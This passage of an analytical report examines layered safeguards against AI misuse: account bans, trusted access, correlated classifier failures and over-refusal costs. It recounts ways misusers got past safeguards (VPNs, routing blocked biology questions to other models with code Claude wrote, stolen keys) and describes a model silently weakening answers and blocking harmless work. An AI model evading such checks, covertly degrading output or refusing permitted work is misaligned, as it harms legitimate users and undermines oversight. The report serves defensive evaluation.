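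Monitoring also comes too late when the user has finished building something that runs without the model. A consultant who probably worked with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to design a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. The platform runs on local models, so banning the consultant stopped further design work but not the surveillance. A group in Yemen that used Claude to write missile guidance software had also already built an offline simulator.

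### What companies disclose

Anthropic's September report covers seven kinds of misuse, from fraud to weapons development. It describes the cases as unusually notable or novel, so they don't show how common misuse is or what share Anthropic catches. Only one case, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Fable or Mythos models. That is mildly encouraging about the newer safeguards, but Fable 5 went on sale only near the end of the reporting period.

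The report also gives a rough indication of how common misuse is among users with a worrying affiliation. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science and probably harmless, though some could also have had military uses.

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned accounts behind two influence campaigns. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russian campaign ran a fake research center in Latin America, whose local staff seem not to have known whom they worked for. Its operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, and some of the false claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranian campaign used seven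 invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets.

OpenAI blocks access from Russia, but the Russian operators got around this with VPNs, as did the Iranians. The Iranian articles appeared over about 15 months, from July 2025 to October 2026, the month of the announcement. Monitoring eventually found the campaign, but presumably after most of the articles had been published.

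The bans may not have hurt either campaign much. OpenAI said both closely resembled operations from before AI, with some of the work made easier. The people behind the Russian accounts mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). A propaganda operation can continue if its staff have to write those reports themselves. The reports did help OpenAI understand the campaigns, and exposure may do more damage than the loss of the accounts. But OpenAI didn't name the outlets that had published the Iranian articles, so their readers can't tell which ones to distrust.

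### Why a count of bans says little

Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 and later analyzed them as a group. A rise in this number could mean that monitoring improved or that misuse became more common, which have opposite implications for safety. The count also excludes anyone the company failed to detect.

The number of banned accounts is a poor measure of the harm prevented. The Alibaba pool would add nearly 5,000 to a count of bans, but it belonged to one organization, which quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian team designing an autonomous drone swarm, but eight of those accounts had been used only for ordinary freelance work. To estimate the harm a ban prevented, Anthropic would have to know how much more the user could have done with the model than without it, and how soon the user came back.

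The platform behind the chikungunya application came back within days of the ban. Within weeks, its operator was using new consumer subscriptions and identities. The operator also improved a feature that sent sensitive biology questions to more permissive models from other companies, with an automatic test that failed if such a question reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the operator had described it as a fix for excessive refusals. The ban therefore pushed the riskiest requests to other models, and its benefit depends on how much worse those models were.

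OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned after a ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. In February 2026, OpenAI again warned that people misusing AI may use different models for different parts of their work.

Companies could publish more informative numbers: how long a misuser works before being banned, how much a replacement account costs, and what share of planted test accounts the monitoring catches. Redwood Research proposes a version of the last test. A red team that knows the general design of the system tries to make about 50 varied requests related to bioterrorism, and the company passes only if it would almost certainly have caught them. Such a test would help estimate monitoring's ΔR, which can't be estimated from a list of closed accounts.

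### Checking who is asking

Reviewers often have to guess who a user is. One Chinese user who was designing a defense against torpedoes claimed to be a US defense manufacturer. An AI company can check such a claim by asking the user for documents.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes making the answer depend on verified facts about the user. A classifier sorts each reply into a risk category, such as advanced virology. The system then checks whether the user has the credentials for that category, which might be an institutional email address and confirmation from the institution. It requires no credentials for ordinary questions and refuses clearly harmful requests from everyone.

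Wybitul's proposal to limit sensitive topics to verified users would help against tasks split into harmless-looking questions, because a question about viral proteins still falls under advanced virology. An unverified user wouldn't get the answers to combine. The proposal is only a design, though, and Wybitul leaves open how to draw the categories and check credentials. He also concedes that it would reduce privacy, make access unequal and add friction for users.

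A harder problem is that credentials show where people work, not what they intend. The users in Anthropic's biology cases were working scientists, several of them in state-supported programs, and many could presumably have provided an institutional email address. Verification would have kept them out only if the company had also decided which institutions to trust. The same problem arises in security work. One extortionist in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two of the victim companies. A company verifying users could easily mistake that record for proof of good character.

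Redwood Research proposes that an AI company remove advanced biology from its main model's training data and sell a second model that has the knowledge. Customers for the second model would show a passport and pay perhaps five times as much, and experts would review their most suspicious requests. A ban would be more effective for these customers, because they couldn't easily get another passport and the company could give the police their real names.

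The separate service would also raise the base rate, the share of screened conversations that are malicious. Suppose 1 million of the 100 million conversations in the earlier example concern advanced biology, including all 100 malicious ones. The same detector would then produce 99 correct flags and about 1,000 wrong ones, so one flag in 11 would be right instead of one in 1,000. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because biologists' questions look more alarming than most people's.

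Current programs are closer to Wybitul's design, with one underlying model and different safeguards for different users. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described two programs for Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Fable 5.1. The Cyber Verification Program already gave defenders looser safeguards on some smaller models and was due to add Mythos. The Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, had enrolled its first participants. It loosens the biology safeguards for professional research and leaves the others in place.

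OpenAI's program for security researchers, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the company later added tiers for people willing to prove more about their defensive work. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states the principle that access should grow with trust, validation and safeguards.

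Trusted access mainly reduces the cost of the other layers, by letting legitimate users do work that classifiers would otherwise block. As an invented example, suppose a program lets 10,000 researchers each do $5,000 more useful work a year, or $50 million in total. Ignoring the cost of the checks, the program is worthwhile against a $10 billion attack if it raises the yearly chance of one by less than 0.5 percentage points. Against a $5 trillion pandemic, the limit is 0.001 percentage points. Virologists may therefore need much stricter vetting than security researchers.

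### Two airport programs

TSA PreCheck is the closest airport equivalent to trusted access. Travelers who pay a fee and pass a background check can keep their shoes on and leave their laptops in their bags. This saves them time and lets officers concentrate on people they know less about.

PreCheck's troubles began when TSA extended expedited screening to people it had not vetted. To fill the fast lanes, TSA used a process called managed inclusion, screening ordinary passengers on the spot with officers, dogs and explosives tests. GAO reported in 2014 that TSA had tested the parts of this process but not how well they worked together. In 2015 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general described how a notorious felon, once a member of a domestic terrorist group, got expedited screening without applying for PreCheck. An automated risk assessment had approved the traveler, and when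 an officer recognized the person and told a supervisor, the supervisor said to let the traveler through.

AI companies will be similarly tempted to expand a trusted program faster than they can vet people, because each customer they exclude is a lost sale and often has a legitimate complaint. The felon's case also suggests that verified status should never cancel out other evidence about a user. Wybitul's proposal allows for this, since verified users' activity would still be logged.

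TSA's behavior detection program resembles account monitoring more closely. Trained officers watched passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception and sent suspicious ones for extra screening. According to a 2010 GAO report, about 2 billion passengers boarded at airports with the program between 2004 and 2008. Officers picked out about 152,000 of them, which led to about 1,100 arrests for offenses such as immigration violations and outstanding warrants. TSA didn't know of any terrorists among them. GAO also found that at least 16 people later linked to terrorist plots had passed through these airports, on at least 23 occasions, though nobody knows whether they showed any of the signs.

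The arrests were real, but like a count of bans, they didn't measure whether the program achieved its purpose. In 2013 GAO reviewed the research and concluded that people can detect deception from behavior about as well as chance, or slightly better. It recommended that TSA limit funding for the program, which had cost about $900 million since 2007. By 2017 TSA had revised its list of signs, and GAO found no valid evidence for 28 of the 36 signs on the new list.

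Account monitoring starts from much better evidence than TSA's, since a request for missile guidance code reveals more about a person's plans than sweating in a queue does. But some of the signals in Anthropic's report are closer to sweating in how little they reveal, because plenty of honest people also use a VPN, a privacy-focused email provider or a randomly generated username. A company can sensibly use these signals to choose accounts for a closer look, but banning people for them could repeat TSA's mistake. The company can also find out which signals work by comparing confirmed cases with a random sample of ordinary accounts, which TSA could hardly do with so few terrorists.

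### Privacy, exclusion and stolen accounts

Anthropic loosened its 30-day data retention rule in September because businesses resisted it, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Under the replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, eligible customers will keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. Until the system is ready for them, they can use Fable 5.1 with no data retention.

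Customers then do the reviewing themselves. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that automatic alerts go to the customer and that nobody at Anthropic reads them. This protects privacy and saves Anthropic staff time, but the customer must pay for the reviewers. It should work well when a bank wants to catch a dishonest employee or a stolen login, but it can't work when the customer is the one misusing the model, unless Anthropic can still act on the automatic alerts.

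The chikungunya case shows the danger of keeping no records. The platform sent its traffic through a service with zero data retention, so Anthropic could not see the content, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through such services after the bans. Anthropic says the new system matches the privacy of zero retention while remaining state of the art at preventing misuse. It has published no test comparing the two, and the months without any retention leave a gap in the meantime.

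Identity checks can be less intrusive if the company requires them only for suspicious accounts. Anthropic can require proof of identity when its systems detect signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that don't provide it. Most users then never have to show identification. But the check comes only after an account has attracted attention, so a careful misuser may never face one.

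Trusted access also leaves people out. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to some US organizations, although Anthropic said it was working with the government to add others, including some abroad. A foreign hospital defending itself against hackers could have to wait even if it was as deserving as an American one. Programs that rely on institutions can also exclude independent researchers. Anthropic, for instance, limits its discounted team plan for scientists to lead researchers at academic and nonprofit institutions. That plan isn't a safety measure, but a security program with the same rule would exclude the freelancers who find many software flaws.

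Finally, criminals have a reason to steal trusted accounts. In one of Anthropic's cases, they took an AI access key from a victim's software supplier and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Such traffic appears to come from a legitimate customer, at least at first. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI has responded by requiring individual members of its cyber program to log in with a hardware-backed passkey from September 1, 2026. This makes it much harder to take over an account with a stolen password, but it doesn't stop a verified member from misusing the model or answering questions for somebody else, so OpenAI still has to monitor trusted accounts.

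## How much a further layer adds when layers fail together

The usual argument for adding a layer is that miss rates multiply. If a model's refusals miss 10 percent of harmful requests and a classifier also misses 10 percent, the two together should miss 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent. A third layer with the same miss rate should reduce that to 0.1 percent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents this multiplication as the claim behind defense in depth, and says that everyone recommends layers but nobody works out how much each one adds.

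The multiplication is correct only if the layers fail independently, so that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other. That is doubtful for refusals and classifiers, because both depend on the same text and the same disguised request may get past both.

### What overlap does to the arithmetic

For any two layers that face the same requests,

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

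Here p₁ and p₂ are the two layers' miss rates (not the chance of an attack, as in the net-benefit formula), and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If the misses are independent, ρ is 0 and the formula reduces to p₁p₂. If the layers miss exactly the same requests, ρ is 1. The formula is exact because it only rearranges the definition of a correlation, but ρ is hard to determine.

If each layer has a miss rate of 0.1 and the correlation ρ between their misses is 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055. Together the two layers miss 5.5 percent of harmful requests, more than five times the 1 percent they would miss if they failed independently.

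| Correlation of misses (ρ) | Requests both layers miss | Share of the first layer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| −0.11 | 0% | 100% |
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Even at a correlation of 0.5, the second layer nearly halves the number of harmful requests that get through, so overlap lowers a layer's value but doesn't justify dismissing it. Suppose the second layer costs $10 million a year and guards against an attack that would cost $10 billion, and that risk falls in proportion to the requests stopped. If the layers are independent, the second one removes 9 percent of the original risk and breaks even at an attack probability of 1.1 percent a year. At a correlation of 0.5, it removes 4.5 percent and breaks even at 2.2 percent, and at 0.8 it breaks even at 5.6 percent. The order also matters, because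 whichever layer an appraisal counts second gets less credit.

A correlation can also look reassuringly low when the weaker layer misses everything the stronger one misses and so adds nothing. If one layer misses 5 percent of requests and another misses 50 percent, this complete overlap gives a ρ of only about 0.23, the highest value possible at those miss rates.

A company that only wants to know how much a new layer adds doesn't need ρ. It can collect the attacks that get past the existing layers and count how many the new layer stops. Anthropic in effect did this in a 2025 test. The refusals and the input classifier let through 2 percent of attacks, and the output classifier cut that to 0.5 percent. It therefore caught three-quarters of what the others missed, and that figure already accounts for any overlap. But good layers let few attacks through to test on, and the result holds only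 for attacks like those in the sample.

### Why separate layers miss the same attacks

Engineers who build backup systems faced this problem long before AI companies did. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, report that when separate teams wrote versions of the same program, experiments found that the versions' failures were quite strongly correlated. Two versions that each fail once in 1,000 uses would therefore fail together more often than once in a million, the rate if failures were independent, as some engineers had hoped. The combined systems were still much more reliable on average than single versions.

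One reason is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Littlewood and Strigini apply this to pairs of intrusion detectors, programs that look for signs of hacking on a network. For each possible attack x, detector A has some chance θ_A(x) of missing it, and detector B has a chance θ_B(x). Even if the two detectors work entirely separately on any given attack,

chance that both miss = Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

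Q_A and Q_B are the detectors' average miss rates. The last term, the covariance, is positive when the attacks that A tends to miss are also the ones B tends to miss.

Suppose 90 percent of attacks are easy and 10 percent are hard, and each of two detectors misses 1 percent of the easy attacks and 91 percent of the hard ones. Each detector alone misses 10 percent of all attacks. Together they miss 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91², or about 8.3 percent, which is hardly better.

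The covariance can also work in the defender's favor. Suppose A misses 1 percent and B misses 19 percent of one type of attack, the rates are reversed for a second type, and each type makes up half of all attacks. Each detector still misses 10 percent overall, but together they miss only 0.19 percent, about a fifth of what independence would give. Littlewood and Strigini use the term "tailored diversity" for choosing each layer to be strong against whatever is most likely to get past the others. The two best detectors on a ranked list may therefore make a worse pair than the best one and a mediocre one with different weaknesses. To find such pairs, a company needs each detector's miss rate for each type of attack, because an overall average hides the differences between types.

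### One cause that defeats every layer

Layers can also fail together because a single event disables them all. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, dates the nuclear industry's first guideline on modeling it to 1975. When a component is found to be deficient, its backups may have the same fault. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, this possibility often accounts for a substantial part of the risk the deficiency adds.

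A simple model assumes that a share β of each layer's misses comes from a cause that hits every layer at once. If each of n layers misses a share q of attacks, all of them miss

βq + (1 − β)qⁿ

For two layers, β equals ρ. In the table, each layer misses 10 percent of attacks, and a tenth of those misses come from the shared cause.

| Number of layers | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, with the shared cause |
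|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.09% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.009% |

With four layers, multiplying the miss rates understates the remaining risk about a hundredfold, even though the correlation is only 0.1. More layers of the same sort cannot bring the miss rate below 1 percent. The shared cause barely changes the value of the fourth layer, which removes 0.081 percentage points of risk instead of 0.09. But a fourth layer that also missed 10 percent of attacks and was immune to the shared cause would remove about 0.98 points, twelve times as much. A company should therefore be willing to pay far more for a layer that fails for different reasons than for another layer like the ones it has.

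It isn't always obvious what counts as different. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the 13 root servers that the internet's address system depends on. Spreading them around the world protects them against fires and floods. If each server has its own well-chosen password, guessing them all takes about 13 times the effort of guessing one. But if all 13 run software with the same hidden flaw, attacking them all takes little more effort than attacking one.

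AI safeguards could also plausibly fail together from a shared cause. Anthropic trained its first input and output classifiers on examples generated from one written list of rules, so both could miss a dangerous topic that the list left out. A stolen trusted-access account is probably worse, because it gets the thief past the identity check, loosens the classifiers, and makes the traffic look to reviewers like a professional's normal work.

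Stewart and Mueller assumed in their study of 18 airport security layers that the layers work independently. They point out that having an air marshal on the plane doesn't affect how well dogs do their job. They concede that passengers might be less willing to tackle a bomber if they knew a marshal was there, but argue that such effects would hardly change the total.

The defense shows that the layers don't interfere with each other, but the same plots can still be hard for every layer to stop. Stewart and Mueller's own figures suggest that this difficulty depends on the attacker. They estimate that the layers stop 97.9 percent of lone bombers, compared with 93.1 percent of bombers from an organized group, because a lone bomber is more likely to be caught at the checkpoint and to build a dud. An organized group's skill therefore makes at least two layers less effective. Intelligence and police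 work partly offset this, because they work better against groups than against loners.

### Seven safeguards around two small models

Researchers can measure overlap between AI safeguards directly, though few have. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model, and tested them with 100 harmful requests. The seven were:

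- a guard classifier that judges both requests and replies
- two probes, one reading an early stage of the main model's processing and one the middle
- two filters that look for unnatural text
- an instruction reminding the model to refuse harmful requests
- a wrapper that runs several slightly altered copies of each request and goes with the majority result

An automated attack that took account of each safeguard tried to get every request answered, and the researchers repeated the whole exercise three times.

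Without safeguards, the attack succeeded 74 percent of the time. The guard classifier cut that rate to 3 percent, and the wrapper cut it to 65 percent. The other five safeguards made no clear difference.

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three questions that people tend to run together when they ask whether safeguards overlap:

| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Are the same harmful behaviors vulnerable? | Attack each safeguard separately and compare which of the 100 requests the attacker eventually gets answered |
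| Do the safeguards miss the same inputs? | Show every safeguard exactly the same text and compare what each lets through |
| Can an attacker defeat the whole stack? | Attack all the safeguards working together |

The answer to one question doesn't settle the others. Two safeguards may both be beatable on the same request, but only with different wordings, so that each would catch the wording that beats the other. They would then look identical on the question about behaviors and complementary on the question about inputs, which is the one the joint-miss formula describes. The formula still doesn't describe the whole stack, because a safeguard that alters the request or the reply changes what later safeguards receive.

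If the guard is left out, the correlations between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the attack repeatedly on the model with no safeguards, the results of different runs had an average correlation of 0.62, because some requests are easier to get answered than others whatever safeguards are in place. This is the effect that Littlewood and Strigini described. No pair of safeguards was clearly above that level, so their correlations are not strong evidence of shared blind spots. Adjusting for the difficulty of each request removed 71 percent of the correlation. The safeguards still aren't independent, but their overlap comes mostly from the requests and the model, so swapping one safeguard for another may not reduce it much.

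The researchers next ran the same 800 attack prompts through all seven safeguards. One of the text filters and the early probe had a correlation of 1 because neither blocked anything. Four of the seven passed nearly every prompt to the model unchanged, while the guard blocked 786.

A layer can block many prompts and still add almost no protection beyond what the other layers provide. In a repeat on Llama-2-7B, a model that refuses more readily, the middle probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts. This hardly changed which attacks succeeded, because most of the blocked prompts would have failed anyway.

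One can predict how often the full stack of safeguards would fail by counting the requests on which every safeguard failed when attacked alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared that prediction with the results of attacks on the assembled stack.

| Safeguards | Predicted attack success | Measured attack success | Best single safeguard in the stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven, on Vicuna | 2% | 2% | 3% |
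| Six without the guard, on Vicuna | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Six without the guard, on Llama-2 | 1% | 6% | 5% |

Wherever the safeguards failed often enough for a meaningful comparison, the combined safeguards did worse than expected from their individual results. On Vicuna, all six together still beat the best single safeguard by about 7 percentage points. The researchers also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

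Multiplying the six safeguards' attack success rates would have predicted a rate of about 14 percent on Vicuna instead of 57. Most of that error comes from counting the main model's own resistance six times, because each rate already counts as failures the roughly one in four requests that the attack couldn't get answered even without safeguards. Anyone who multiplies published attack success rates from different safeguards will make the same mistake.

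### Interference between layers

Alotaibi and Ahmed set every adjustable threshold to block only 1 percent of a collection of ordinary instructions, then tried 100 harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. Vicuna alone refused 8. When the safeguards were tested one at a time, 60 of the requests were refused by at least one of them, so the stack should have refused 60. It refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. On another set of 400 harmless requests, the stack refused 398.

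The extra refusals seem to arise because two of the safeguards change what the model reads or writes, and others then react to the changed version. Measuring each safeguard alone can't reveal this. The joint-miss formula doesn't capture it either, because it treats the two layers' miss rates as fixed, and interference changes them.

A company that already had the guard would have been much worse off adding the other six safeguards. With the guard alone, the first attack succeeded 3 percent of the time and the system refused 26 of the 100 harmless requests. With all seven safeguards, the attack succeeded 2 percent of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the system refused 83 of the harmless requests.

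Airport security has a similar problem. A committee of the US Transportation Research Board made the classic argument for layers, that they back each other up and that attackers find it much harder to work out their chances against several barriers than against one. RAND's *Costs, Benefits, and Efficiency of Aviation Security Measures* (2012) agrees that layers can reinforce each other and provide more security together than they would separately, but warns that they can also interfere with each other and provide less. For example, if screening makes all passengers agitated, officers looking for nervous behavior will find it harder to spot a terrorist.

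Reason's *RAND Does What the TSA Won't* quotes two more examples from the full study. Screeners may become less vigilant once a body scanner does part of their job, and a layer that raises many false alarms can take up staff who would otherwise run other layers. Both are possibilities, and the quoted passages include no measurements of how often they occur.

Both have counterparts at an AI company. Reviewers who have to check 100,000 false flags from a classifier have less time for accounts that another signal flagged. A team may also put less work into training a model to refuse if it knows that a classifier will catch the same requests. That could explain why SecureBio saw few refusals from the early GPT-6.2 Astra without its classifiers, though there may have been other reasons.

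One layer can just as plausibly strengthen another. Stewart and Mueller estimate that if half of all passengers use PreCheck, the checkpoint's chance of stopping a bomber rises from 25 to 30 percent. RAND argues that such a program can improve overall security even if some attackers get into it, provided the airport spends the freed-up resources on screening other people. An AI company that enrolls security researchers in trusted access and then lays off the reviewers who used to read their flags would save money but lose this benefit.

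### A different attack, a different answer

Alotaibi and Ahmed also tried a second kind of automated attack, which made about a thirtieth as many attempts per request. It was generally much less effective than the first, and succeeded only 22 percent of the time on Vicuna without safeguards. But with the guard, it still succeeded 19 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for the first attack.

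The guard's risk reduction, measured against the unprotected model, therefore fell from 96 percent under the first attack to about 13 percent under the second. These figures may slightly understate the guard's effect because, in the first attack at least, each search against a safeguard began with prompts already tried on the bare model, which gave attackers a head start. Still, a company that had tested only the first attack would have thought the guard nearly sufficient and seen little reason to pay for another layer. Yet a layer that caught things the guard missed could have been worth a great deal against the second attack.

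Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that overlap depends on the particular stack, attacker and model, and that any figure quoted for it should name all three. They also recommend treating an estimate made with a weak attacker as an upper limit on how different the layers are, because a stronger attacker will look for whatever the layers have in common.

The experiment provides little evidence about how well today's commercial safeguards work. Both models are small and date from 2023, the attacks were single exchanges, and most of the seven safeguards were too weak to matter. Frontier companies use classifiers built for specific dangers and put far more work into them. Adding the guard to the other six safeguards cut attack success from 57 to 2 percent, so the experiment doesn't show that layers are useless. But it can't show how two strong layers would combine, because a correlation between misses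 is almost impossible to measure when one of the layers hardly ever misses. On Llama-2, the full stack stopped all 300 attacks, so there were no misses to analyze.

### Adding a different kind of check

Newer evidence comes from a related problem, stopping AI agents from taking dangerous actions such as deleting a company's database. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested two kinds of check on 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. One was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the action's text. The other was an AI judge, a language model that reads the action and gives a verdict. Yang used four judges, including GPT-5.5 and several Claude models.

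| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two judges' figures imply a correlation of about 0.43 between their failures, close to the 0.5 in the opening example. The rules and the judge together performed almost exactly as they would if their failures were independent, so adding a different kind of layer to a judge helped much more than adding a second judge, even though that layer was slightly worse on its own.

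To express this as a single number, Yang asks how many independent layers would perform as well as the real stack:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. Two layers that each miss 10 percent and together miss 5.5 percent are worth ln(0.055) / ln(0.1), or 1.26 layers. If any action that a check passed to a human counts as a miss, pairs of AI judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and a judge paired with the rules was worth 1.9 to 2.1. All four judges together were worth only 1.65 layers. They let through 19 of the 560 dangerous actions, and adding the rules reduced that to two.

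A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to what it added. Yang extended the rules with a pack aimed at cloud computing, which lowered their miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent. But the pack added nothing to any group of three judges, because those judges already stopped every dangerous action it newly caught. Using judges from different companies didn't help much either, because a judge from a third vendor overlapped with the Claude judges about as much as they did with each other.

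These results support advice like FAR.AI's to add independent filters, but only if "independent" means more than a separate product. They don't show that a list of text patterns is a strong safeguard. On actions from an unfamiliar field, the rules missed 53 percent of what they should have blocked. For one of the other two sets of actions, the developers had added rules after seeing what the old ones missed, which makes the result look better than it should. The statistical tests detected no overlap, but this doesn't establish independence.

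Most importantly, nobody was trying to beat Yang's checks. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them. The rules would then add no protection beyond the judge's, even if the two had looked independent in testing. Fixed rules are probably more exposed to this than most layers, because an attacker who learns them can predict exactly what they will miss.

Among the safeguards around a frontier model, refusals and classifiers are the most likely to fail together, as two AI judges can, because they interpret the same text in similar ways. Account monitoring can draw on payment details and months of history, and identity checks on documents, so both should miss different people than the text-based layers do. They may therefore add more protection than their own catch rates suggest. No company has published the figures that would confirm this. To get them, a company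 would have to let a red team attack the full set of safeguards, then remove one layer and let the team adapt before attacking again. If the team kept using methods tuned to the full set, the missing layer would look less important than it was.

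## What false alarms cost legitimate users

Current classifiers add little to the cost of running a model, but the losses from blocked legitimate work can be large, and they don't appear on any company's bill. Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented case, because Anthropic published some of its own rates and frustrated users measured others.

### The first two days of Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, its classifiers sent most requests about biology and chemistry to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average and admitted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

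One of those requests came from Rob Patro of COMBINE-lab, a genomics research group. He maintains salmon, a widely used program for analyzing RNA sequencing data, and wanted help rewriting it in the programming language Rust. He had already moved several of the lab's programs to Rust, mostly with older Claude models. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) reports that the system immediately flagged his detailed plan, which included testing instructions, and offered to send it to Opus 4.8 instead.

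The request's only connection to biology was that biologists use the program. Patro later finished the rewrite, so he lost only some preparation time and whatever Fable 5 would have saved him.

Osmani, a software engineer, collected more trivial examples, including code with a variable named "DNA" and a question about the model's favorite lobe-finned fish. He suspected that the US government's export-control review had pushed Anthropic to make the filter more sensitive. That might explain some later blocks, but Patro's block came on launch day, three days before the government imposed the controls. Anthropic also says it chose the broad biology block deliberately.

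The angriest complaints were about a restriction that users couldn't see. Anthropic disclosed in its 319-page system card that Fable 5 would quietly give weaker answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. The company expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). AI researchers called it sabotage. By the next day Anthropic had apologized, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff", and promised to make the restriction visible.

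### Who is in the 5 percent

The average fallback rate over all sessions is a poor measure of how the classifiers affect people whose work they cover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service has a million sessions and 5 percent of them, or 50,000, involve a fallback. Biologists and chemists account for 30,000 sessions, and 90 percent of those, or 27,000, fall back. The other 23,000 fallbacks are spread over everyone else's 970,000 sessions, a rate of 2.4 percent. The scientists would hardly be able to use the model, even though most users would barely notice the safeguards.

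The average can also improve because users give up. If half of those scientists leave, the overall rate falls from 5 to 3.7 percent, even though the classifier is just as strict. Lambert, in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, quotes a researcher on genomic language models who "won't even try" to talk to Fable and so won't be counted in a fallback rate.

Independent testers did find very uneven rates. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected their results for the June version:

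| Test | Share of tasks that Fable 5 refused or handed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's index of ten general tests | about 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents | about 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% |

These are tests rather than a sample of real use, and they contain more science than most people's conversations. But they suggest that a security researcher could have triggered the classifiers constantly while Anthropic's average stayed below 5 percent. Long tasks are probably also affected more, because each extra step gives a classifier another chance to fire.

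### Refused, redirected or quietly weakened

The outcome of a flagged request depended on how the user reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered it automatically. The API, which most testers used, refused it unless the developer had turned on the fallback to Opus 4.8.

In Vals AI's tests, Fable 5 scored 93.18 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when an older model served as the fallback for refusals. When every refusal counted as a failure, it scored 55.56 percent and dropped from second place to 94th. The older model handled questions like these well enough that the fallback removed nearly all of the loss.

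Having another model take over after a false alarm helps users less when their work needs the newest model. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate was 17.6 percent on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap of about 5 points is only a rough estimate of what users lost.

Users who can see that a fallback model answered can at least decide whether to trust the answer, rephrase the question or use another product. But Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had done the work. A scientist who runs hundreds of analyses automatically could easily miss the switch.

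Silent degradation is worse for honest users, who may spend days building on a deliberately weakened answer. It also affects people whose requests never trigger it, because an AI researcher who knows that some answers are weakened, but not which ones, has to doubt all of them. The burden therefore extends far beyond the 0.03 percent of traffic.

There is a serious argument for secrecy, because an attacker who sees a block knows the attempt has failed and can try another, while a quietly weakened answer gives no such feedback. When Anthropic made the restriction visible, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. But the argument for secrecy is much stronger for a bioweapon recipe than for AI research, where nearly everybody asking has a legitimate job and the company doing the blocking is a competitor.

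### August, September and November

Before Anthropic replaced its biology classifier, some users had sessions stop partway through harmless work, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. After the change, on August 6 or 7 (press reports and Anthropic's own page differ), Anthropic reported about 85 percent fewer biology fallbacks across its products. Questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork became much less likely to trigger a fallback, and doctors could get more help with clinical tasks.

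Professional biologists gained much less. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic did not report how many harmful requests the new classifier still caught.

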